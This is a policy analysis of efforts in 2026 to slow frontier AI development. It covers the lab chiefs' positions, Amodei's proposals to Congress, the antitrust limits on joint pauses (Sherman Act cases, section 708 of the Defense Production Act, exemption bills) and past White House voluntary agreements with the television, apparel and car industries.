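The chief executives seemed closest to agreement on 12 September, when Amodei called for a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Besides Altman and Musk, the supporters included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. But they had agreed on few details. Two months later, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody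 knew what "pacing" meant or how to carry it out.

Anthropic has made the most detailed requests. In June, Amodei wrote that government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the company also proposed civil penalties tied to a developer's worldwide revenue, which would rise with repeated violations. Amodei opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

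OpenAI published a federal framework in June that would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's body for testing frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on it, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), objected that OpenAI had listed duties without saying what had to exist before companies could carry them out. On 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They supported building smarter AI but called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

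Amodei wants to slow down so that safety research can catch up, which suggests that a company could go ahead once it has. But Altman and Brockman warned that even perfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend, could be beyond human control if it was far beyond human understanding, and better safety research alone would not remove that worry.

Google DeepMind and Microsoft have supported government action in broader terms. Hassabis endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports both positions. Companies that want very different limits could accept either one.

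Meta has been the least interested of the large developers in a common pace. In September, Zuckerberg took the view that each company has reason enough to train safely. On that view, an agreement would add little. After signing the accord, he called it "a start", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

**xAI** has a less detailed position. ABC News counted Musk with Amodei and Altman among those seeking more government oversight.

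Nvidia opposed a slowdown. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted AI developed "as fast as we can" and put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) pointed out that a few weeks earlier he had said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two views are compatible, since a lab can slow itself down without an agreement with others, but the later remark still made a common limit harder to negotiate.

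### State law, liability, open models and China

The companies also have to decide what they would accept in exchange for federal rules. One possibility is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for "surgical" preemption. States would lose authority over the safety functions that a federal law covered, but could still regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection. Anthropic wanted existing state rules to stand until Congress passed something at least as rigorous. By November, Amodei wanted federal law to set minimum requirements that states could add to, which would give companies less of the uniformity that makes a federal law attractive to them.

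David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar and now co-chair of the President's science and technology council, wanted product liability rather than government approval to discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Under product liability law, makers pay for harm their products cause. Sacks thought the labs could slow down without asking for anything in return. Lawsuits are already a real risk for the labs. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

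With liability, officials do not have to predict which models are dangerous. But as Askell and colleagues noted in 2019, courts act after the harm, and a company cannot pay for damage larger than its assets. Liability therefore suits ordinary accidents better than the internet-wide attack that Amodei fears.

Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make the models work, so anyone can download, run and alter them. This lets small companies build on the work of large ones and outside researchers study the models. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, so government power to reverse a release would have little effect. Parekh describes open models and China as subjects of a long-running dispute between Amodei and Huang.

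Amodei wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China. These controls would protect the American lead in AI, which he says is rarely more than six to twelve months, and so give American companies room to slow down. But they would also reduce Nvidia's sales.

### Investors, chip sales and developers outside the deal

A stock market listing can make restraint harder. Anthropic sold its first shares to the public in the fall of 2026. According to a report cited by Karpf, it had planned to tell investors that its products could address a market worth $30 trillion. Shareholders who buy on that expectation may not welcome a delayed model. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can legally weigh a public purpose against profit, but it still needs investors' money.

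In the one clear test so far, investors did not punish a company for slowing down. When Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, Parekh wrote, citing Reuters. The rise may have had other causes, and six weeks is a short delay. Listing on the stock market also gives a company a new reason to keep its word, because shareholders can sue over false statements about important matters, including whether it is keeping a safety promise.

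Nvidia's interests differ from those of the AI developers that buy its chips. It sells to many competitors and profits when they race to buy more. A limit that lowered their demand for chips would reduce Nvidia's sales, whereas an AI developer would at least see its rivals held back too. Nvidia would also lose if a disaster turned the public or governments against AI, but Huang doesn't think the extreme dangers are real. Hsiao (2026) reported in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* that Huang suggested the alarm over AI-driven cyberattacks is also a sales pitch. Both the labs and Nvidia have products to sell, so their commercial interests don't settle how dangerous the models are.

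Some safety work makes products better, and customers pay for reliability. But waiting to use a new model, or holding it back from release, slows a company down by design. At the White House on 29 September, Huang said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". If that were always true, the safest company would also be the fastest, and there would be no dilemma.

The accord also left out some developers, including Microsoft and the Chinese companies. In the worked example, suppose each of the five rivals has a 0.95 chance of complying, which was enough before, but a seventh developer that hasn't signed has only an even chance of staying below the limit. If its breach hurts the others as much as a signer's would, the value of keeping the deal falls from 6.6 to 0.8, and the original six have reason to break it.

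The damage an outsider does by ignoring a delay depends on how far behind it is. A developer a year behind the leaders could ignore a short delay and still not catch up. A longer delay has to cover more outsiders, because more of them could catch up while it lasts.

### Amodei's November proposal

On 30 November Amodei set out what Congress should require of companies at or near the frontier. The reason for turning to legislation was simple: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." A law could bind developers that had signed nothing and punish those that cheated. It would also avoid some of the antitrust problems that arise when rivals agree on limits among themselves. The proposal had five parts:

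1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the dangers whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models. The government could block a release, or training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
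3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every company would have to admit the outside evaluators of the September plan, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
4. **A speed limit.** A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models until a waiting period had passed, initially 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen it.
5. **Capability thresholds.** A company could not train or deploy a model above a certain capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

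The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Amodei noted that the term covers a wide range of work, from writing routine code for filtering data to a future system building its successor without human involvement. A waiting period would let AI assist with research while giving people time to examine each major advance.

Anthropic also adopted its own measures, which Amodei called experiments. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making later ones more capable, though safety work can continue. It postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January. It began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse.

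Amodei believes that such steps can start a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become interested in the practice. In terms of the worked example, this reduces what a company loses by cooperating alone. Amodei admitted that this approach works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

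Critics who want a longer slowdown found the measures weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated their effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied from January 2027 to every improvement in an AI model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day version, if kept up, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

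These median forecasts are very uncertain and depend on the group's assumptions about how AI research will speed up, but they are still useful for comparing the measures. Even the 60-to-90-day wait would probably not use up the whole American lead over China, if Amodei is right that the lead is six to twelve months. Lifland thinks safety research needs many years, longer than any national lead could provide. He therefore wants to stop AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate with China. So their dispute is mostly about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe.

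In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) also wanted a full stop, and compared the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The wait is too small a sacrifice to prove that Anthropic would accept a limit that seriously set it back, but it gives rivals something specific to match.

### The charge of regulatory capture

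Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would gain from rules their smaller competitors could not afford. A large lab with one family of models can spread the cost of audits and assessments over very high sales. A small company that adapts many models for different customers might have to pay again for each model. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also reported that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

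Much of the argument is about the threshold at which the rules would apply. Sacks objected to a cutoff of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of the total computing used to train a model. He said this was about a hundredth of the computing used to train the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. As computing becomes cheaper, a fixed cutoff would cover more companies every year.

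Sacks had made the same complaint in October about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. But he conceded then that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Amodei also says the law should apply only at or near the frontier, so a higher cutoff would address part of Sacks's complaint. But it would also exempt more of the smaller models, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about these too, especially those that people can download and strip of their protections.

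Another reply is that the speed limit would first affect whichever company had the most capable model, and in September Karpf thought Anthropic was winning. A company trying to protect its lead would not obviously ask for that rule. But an equal delay for everyone would leave the companies in the same order, and audit costs would still burden the smallest companies most. The charge is therefore stronger against the testing and paperwork than against the waiting period.

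Some people who favor regulation also distrust the labs' role in designing it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump foolish to say that AI needed no rules, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. This objection is a reason for Congress to get its cutoff and cost estimates from someone other than the companies that would have to comply, but unlike Sacks's, it is not an argument against strict limits.

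## What antitrust law lets rival AI companies agree

A deal between rival companies can break antitrust law because it assures each company that the others will hold back. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A company that breaks it can face a criminal fine of up to $100 million, and an executive can face up to ten years in prison. Customers who lose money can sue for three times their losses, and state attorneys general can bring their own cases.

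### Per se violations and the rule of reason

Courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", meaning without considering the companies' reasons. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts weigh most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies must then show that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful arrangement would have worked as well.

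The ban on limiting output is the main problem for AI companies. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that a court could see a joint pause as an agreement among competitors to stop developing and selling products, and condemn it per se. The Supreme Court said in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily treat output limits this way. But it used the rule of reason in that case because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things. AI companies would have trouble using that argument, since each can sell its models without agreeing on anything with the others.

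They could also lose under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good. The case for a slowdown depends on a similar argument, that competition makes AI developers careless. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient when the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. This is a reasonable hope, but a company's lawyers can't rely on it.

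### Which agreements carry the most risk

The table sorts possible agreements by how likely they are to cause legal trouble.

| Agreement | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each company independently admits outside evaluators | Very low | The competitors have not agreed on anything |
| Sharing reports of safety incidents | Low | Companies still compete, if the reports leave out prices, costs and release plans |
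| Adopting a common safety test | Low to moderate | Courts usually weigh standards under the rule of reason, but companies can use a test to exclude a rival |
| Delaying releases together | High | Customers wait longer for products because competitors agreed to hold them back |
| Capping training runs | High | The cap limits what companies develop, possibly before anyone has found a danger in a particular model |

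Even low-risk cooperation can worry lawyers. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain the restriction. The companies may also have wanted to keep their unreleased work secret from each other.

A common test becomes riskier if companies control it for their own benefit. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join a private standards association and vote against allowing plastic conduit. They won, and a plastic conduit maker sued. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the largest steel conduit maker was not immune from antitrust law just because many governments adopted the association's code. An AI safety test that only the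 largest companies could afford to pass might lead to a similar suit, especially if those companies had written it.

Agreements to delay also have a worrying precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association over what the industry had presented as joint research on pollution controls, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing the equipment. The companies settled that year. The carmakers were accused of delaying a safeguard, whereas AI companies would be delaying their product so that safeguards could catch up. But the AI companies would still be agreeing with rivals to hold back their own research, as the carmakers allegedly did.

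The legal risk of a pause also depends on how companies design it. Felstead examined a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities triggers a pause at its developer and at others building similar models. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, but high if the companies sign a formal agreement. A middle version, in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor, is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

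Notifying rivals, verifying compliance and penalizing cheating all make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that competitors made an agreement and what its terms were.

### Why official encouragement is not enough

An agreement between competitors does not become legal because the President invited them to lunch and watched them sign it. The leading case is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). In the mid-1930s, the major oil companies in the Midwest organized a program to buy surplus gasoline from independent refiners, which kept prices up. They argued that federal officials had known about the program and supported its aims.

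The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. It ruled that the buying programs had no immunity even if officials had "winked at them or tacitly approved them", because Congress had set a formal procedure for approving such agreements and the companies had not followed it. The same reasoning would apply to an AI agreement that officials praised but did not approve under a law authorizing them to. Even if the Justice Department promised not to sue, customers and states still could.

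### Petitions, review letters and research ventures

Antitrust law lets rival companies jointly ask the government for rules. This protection, the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, is named after two Supreme Court cases from 1961 and 1965. In the first, railroads had run a joint publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover joint efforts to persuade officials, even if the companies hope to weaken competition. The doctrine does not protect shams, in which companies use the government process itself to harm a rival and do not really want the government to act. AI companies can therefore jointly ask Congress to limit how fast they develop AI, but the doctrine would not protect an agreement among them to follow such a limit before Congress acts.

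Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, noted that the department issued several letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic to suppliers of protective equipment and medicine. A favorable letter makes a federal case much less likely but does not rule one out, and private plaintiffs can still sue.

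The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives research partners more lasting protection. Courts must use the rule of reason for qualifying joint ventures, and companies that notify the government in time face actual rather than triple damages. In 2004 Congress extended these benefits to standards organizations, but not to the companies that take part in them. Joint safety research could qualify, but Felstead points out that the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not help with a pause.

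These routes also work slowly. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argued that researchers who find a flaw in several companies' models need to share it at once, often with no formal contract to report, while review letters often take months. Its writers helped shape a bill on the subject, so they have a stake in finding the existing tools inadequate. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argued more optimistically that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

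### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

Section 708 is the closest thing in current law to the official approval that the oil companies lacked. The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the President direct parts of the economy toward national defense. Most of it needs periodic renewal, but section 708 is permanent. It allows competitors to make "voluntary agreements" under close government supervision, in the following steps:

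1. **A finding of danger.** The President finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. The President can delegate the process only to officials whom the Senate has confirmed.
2. **Permission to talk.** Before consulting companies, the delegated official gives the Attorney General and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at least ten days' notice and obtains the Attorney General's approval.
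3. **Supervised meetings.** The official chairs the meetings at which companies develop the agreement. The Attorney General and the FTC chairman, or their delegates, also attend. The government announces each meeting in the Federal Register at least seven days ahead, keeps a full transcript and lets interested people attend unless a legal exemption allows it to close the meeting.
4. **Approval.** The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC chairman, must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose, and publish that finding.
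5. **Monitoring.** The Attorney General and the FTC chairman monitor how companies carry out the agreement. It expires after five years unless they renew it with the responsible official.

Companies that follow these steps gain a defense against federal and state antitrust suits, including private ones. They must prove that their actions fell within the approved agreement, and they lose the defense if the plaintiff shows that they acted in order to violate antitrust law.

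Section 708 could probably cover some AI safety work, because the Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power and communications networks. Amodei fears that AI agents might take over much of the internet, a threat that fits that definition well. Agreements to share incident reports or give officials early access to models would be the easiest to justify.

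Section 708 does not limit agreements to increasing production, but a joint delay is harder to justify. Past agreements have mostly helped companies supply more of something, such as shipping for the military or, in 2020, medical equipment for the pandemic. To approve a delay, the Attorney General would have to explain why separate company decisions, government testing or a narrower agreement would not work. Companies could offer evidence of this if one developer's caution clearly depended on another's, but a court might still question whether Congress meant the law to slow an industry down.

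The bigger obstacle in 2026 was political, because a President who called the danger a hoax was unlikely to find that it threatened national defense. The process could also be slow. The 2020 medical agreement took effect about five months after the declaration of a national emergency, even though the government wanted it. A private lunch does not meet these requirements, so section 708 almost certainly does not protect the accord of 29 September.

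### The lawsuit over the September statements

On Friday 18 September, before any formal pause, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in federal court in northern California. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* that the four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent subscribers nationwide.

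The plaintiffs argue that the companies made an illegal agreement, mainly on 12 September, when Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported it. They say that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money, and they cite the July employee letter as an early sign of coordination. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

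The plaintiffs do not need a signed contract to prove a conspiracy. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a theater chain asked eight film distributors to impose minimum ticket prices, sending each the same letter with all eight named on it. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each distributor knew that the others had the proposal and that it depended on their cooperation. Amodei's essay was similarly an open invitation to competitors, and three replied the same day.

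But the distributors acted on specific terms, while the AI chiefs had endorsed an idea before settling its details. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a suit by telephone and internet subscribers because companies behaving alike is not enough to suggest a secret agreement. The AI companies can argue that their leaders separately took a position in a public debate. The July letter is even weaker evidence, because its signers were asking for government action, and the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects such requests. The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers lost something, which is difficult unless they can point to a product that the alleged agreement delayed.

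The four companies did not immediately respond to Huamani's request for comment. As of early December, news coverage had reported no ruling or formal answer to the complaint. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to be careful about what their chief executives say to each other.

### The argument over a waiver

Amodei had expected some legal trouble. The September essay suggested that the government mediate safety talks between the labs, or at least allow them through a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or new law to start building public confidence in its safety.

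Both positions can be right, because the legal risk depends on whether companies act alone or together. OpenAI can admit evaluators, publish test results and slow its own training without a competitor's permission. Amodei was also interested in shared limits, which carry much greater legal risk. An official cannot simply waive the Sherman Act for the companies. Unless they act under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, they would need an exemption from Congress to stop private suits.

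The antitrust agencies have offered AI companies little reassurance. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against withdrawing them. The agencies invited comments on new guidelines in February 2026, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, was among the groups that asked for explicit protection for AI safety work.

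Ferguson was much less welcoming to the September proposal. On 15 September he said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He worried that the regulations would keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, but the FTC chairman would have to be consulted on any section 708 agreement and has a place on the task force.

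A top US official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that by October the administration was calling the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", or building defenses against competitors.

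Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggested using a standards organization within existing law. Another said industries have long used safety as cover for standards that hurt competition. A third thought that *Professional Engineers* might prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all, and preferred agency guidance because it is easier to change than a law. The Chamber, a business lobby, quoted only seven anonymous answers, so they are a better guide to the main disagreements than to what the profession thinks.

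In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not block companies from sharing information about cyber threats, but Just Security says enough doubt remained for Congress to pass an explicit exemption the next year. Similar guidance could reassure AI companies about federal enforcement, but it would not have stopped the subscribers' suit.

### A narrower exemption in Congress

Congress had a more specific proposal well before Amodei's essay. Representative Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, would have let companies share information about defined AI security risks. It would also have let them coordinate delays in training or releasing AI if they first gave the Attorney General and the FTC written notice of the risk and the planned limit. The companies would have had to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce such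 risks.

The text's information-sharing provision expressly ruled out price-fixing and dividing markets, but the text did not repeat that language for joint delays. It would also have kept notices of delays from the public. Secrecy makes sense if a notice describes a security flaw, but customers or smaller competitors would find it hard to discover that a delay was being used against them.

Senators at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). On 23 July Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a separate bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Latta and the Democrat George Whitesides introduced it in the House, which sent it to the Judiciary Committee.

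The bill covers risks such as help with biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and distillation by China. Distillation means using one model's answers to train another, which can let a competitor copy the first model's abilities cheaply. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presented the bill mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage and included an endorsement from Google. It did not mention that the bill would also protect coordinated delays, which Just Security describes as one of the bill's purposes. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before such a delay, and the department could ask a court to stop a delay likely to increase the risk.

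The strongest evidence that companies need such a law is testimony from Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. Just Security quotes him as saying that antitrust concerns had made members cautious in discussing how to identify distillation and had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Company lawyers may be overcautious, and rivals have other reasons to keep secrets, but these companies held back even though they shared a commercial interest in stopping the copying.

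People who support letting companies share information may not support a joint slowdown. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption to collaborate. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a specified danger threshold. Companies obeying it would not be conspiring and would not need to negotiate the limit with one another.

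## What White House agreements with other industries achieved

Presidents have obtained promises from other industries, with results that range from a binding national rule to very little. The best explanation for the difference is whether the industry faced a law, or a credible threat of one, if the voluntary arrangement failed.

### What a threatened law is worth

Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) models a regulator and a polluter bargaining over a cleanup that a law might otherwise require. Their earlier working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), explains that both might prefer a deal because the company gets more freedom in how it cuts pollution and the government saves administrative costs.

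In simple form, a company accepts voluntary steps when

cost of the steps ≤ *p* × cost of complying with the law

where *p* is the probability that the law passes. If the law would cost the company 100 and has a 30 percent chance, refusing to cooperate has an expected cost of 30. The company will therefore accept steps costing up to 30. If the chance drops to 5 percent, it will accept no more than 5.

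These figures are the most a company would accept. For officials, a deal is worth having if it protects people at least as well as a 30 percent chance of the law would. If steps costing the company 20 would do that, any deal between 20 and 30 suits both sides, and where it falls depends on who bargains better. A President who badly wants a signing ceremony will probably get a deal near 20.

Voluntary steps can also be more efficient. If a company that chose its own methods could do everything the law demands at a cost of 60 instead of 100, spending 30 might provide half of the law's protection. Waiting for a law with a 30 percent chance of passing would provide, on average, only 30 percent of it. Segerson and Miceli concluded that such agreements can be good or bad for the environment, depending partly on bargaining power and the strength of the threat.

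The simple version assumes a fixed chance of a law, but companies spend heavily to change that chance. Cutting it from 30 to 10 percent would save this company 20 on average, so the company has reason to spend up to 20 on lobbying. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* replaces the fixed chance with a contest between environmental and industry lobbies, and still finds that a deal can leave society better off. A cheap promise may also make a law less likely if it persuades legislators that the problem is solved. Officials can weaken the threat of a law too, as Johnson did by favoring self-regulation for AI companies.

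The 1998 model also assumes that the regulator negotiates with one company or one industry representative, as Segerson and Wu (2006) point out. When a threatened law would cover a whole industry, each company may hope that the others will do enough to prevent it. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) examines this free-riding and finds that some companies may still do the work while the rest benefit from it.

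The inequality also assumes that companies do what they promise, which is why Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, added weak enforcement to the problem. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested whether companies that had told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) they would police themselves did so. Companies were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them closely, but less likely if they had promised under an explicit threat of penalties. A threat may therefore get companies to sign an agreement without being enough to make them carry it out.

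Customers, lawsuits and bad publicity can also change a company's behavior when no law is expected. The inequality does not include these pressures, which mattered a good deal in the apparel industry.

### Television ratings

On 29 February 1996, about 30 television and film executives met President Clinton at the White House and promised to create a rating system for their programs by January 1997.

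Three weeks before the meeting, Clinton had signed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which required new television sets to include a V-chip, a device that lets parents block programs by their rating. The Act gave the industry a year to produce ratings that satisfied the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the broadcasting regulator, under the threat that the FCC would otherwise set up a committee to recommend ratings. Broadcasters might have defeated government ratings in court on free speech grounds, but writing their own took little effort and kept them in control.

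In December 1996 a group led by Jack Valenti, the film industry's chief lobbyist, published age labels such as TV-PG and TV-14. Parents' groups and legislators complained that the labels did not describe a program's content. In July 1997 most of the industry agreed to add letters for violence, sex, coarse language and suggestive dialogue, but NBC refused to use them. In return, leading legislators agreed to hold off on further legislation for several years. The FCC approved the system in March 1998.

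Enforcement stayed with the industry. Networks rate their own programs, and viewers can complain to a monitoring board made up mostly of industry representatives.

The labels were soon on most programs, but they were often incomplete. *Rating the TV Ratings* (1998), a study by Dale Kunkel and colleagues for the Kaiser Family Foundation, found that 79 percent of programs containing violence had no violence label, though some of that violence was arguably too mild to need one under the guidelines. A Kaiser survey in 2001 found that only about 7 percent of all parents used a V-chip to block programs, partly because many did not have one or did not know they did. In 2019 the FCC told Congress that the monitoring board had not been open enough to the public.

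The backstop produced the rating system that Congress had demanded by a deadline, but Congress set no standard for the ratings' accuracy, and the industry had little reason to do more than the law required. The industry added content labels only after legislators renewed the pressure.

### Sweatshops and the Fair Labor Association

Clinton announced the Apparel Industry Partnership at the White House in August 1996. A year earlier, officials had found Thai workers held in near-slavery in a garment shop in El Monte, California. In spring 1996, a labor activist told Congress that children in Honduras had sewn clothes sold at Walmart under television host Kathie Lee Gifford's name. The partnership included Nike, Liz Claiborne and other companies, as well as unions, human rights groups and a consumer organization.

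Clothing companies faced little threat of legislation. The Stop Sweatshops Act would have made them liable for wage violations by their American contractors, but Republicans controlled Congress and the bill did not pass. It also would not have covered foreign factories. The companies had more to fear from customers and, by the late 1990s, from students who wanted their universities to stop selling clothes made in sweatshops.

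In April 1997 the partnership published a workplace code. It barred workers under 15, or under 14 where local law allowed, and normally limited the working week to 60 hours including overtime. It also required companies to pay at least the higher of the local minimum wage and the usual industry wage. The members then argued for more than a year over how to check compliance. When a smaller group agreed in November 1998 to create the Fair Labor Association, the main garment workers' union and a coalition of religious investors left. They objected that the code did not require a living wage and that the monitoring was too weak.

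At first companies could choose their own monitors from an accredited list. In 2002 the association began choosing which factories to inspect and sending inspectors without notice, and it later published their findings. A company that ignored the rules could lose its membership, but faced no fine.

*Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (2007), by Richard Locke, Fei Qin and Alberto Brause, examined Nike's own audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries and found that conditions had stayed the same or become worse at almost 80 percent of them. This doesn't prove that monitoring failed, because some suppliers were acceptable to begin with and nobody knows how the suppliers would have done without audits. But Nike was a founding member of the association and spent heavily on monitoring, so one might have expected a larger improvement. The political scientist Mark Anner later studied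 805 of the association's factory audits from 2002 to 2010 and found that inspectors were better at finding problems with pay, hours and safety than at finding violations of workers' right to organize.

The model predicts that companies facing almost no legal threat will offer almost nothing. But these companies offered a code, inspections and public reports because buyers were paying attention. Buyers can see whether a company has a code much more easily than how a factory treats a union organizer.

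### The 2009 agreement with carmakers

On 19 May 2009, President Barack Obama announced national limits on greenhouse gases from cars. Carmakers' executives, union leaders, environmentalists and the governor of California, Arnold Schwarzenegger, joined him for the announcement in the White House Rose Garden.

The carmakers had little bargaining power left. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court had ruled that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, so the EPA had the authority to limit them. California had written its own limits, and more than a dozen states had adopted them. Obama had told the EPA to reconsider its refusal to let those limits take effect, and judges in Vermont and California had rejected the industry's lawsuits. General Motors and Chrysler were surviving on federal loans.

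Regulation was close to certain, so the companies bargained over its form. They signed letters agreeing not to challenge the coming federal rule and to end their lawsuits over the state limits. California agreed that through 2016, companies that met the federal rule would be treated as meeting its own. This gave the companies one national standard, which many AI companies also want from preemption.

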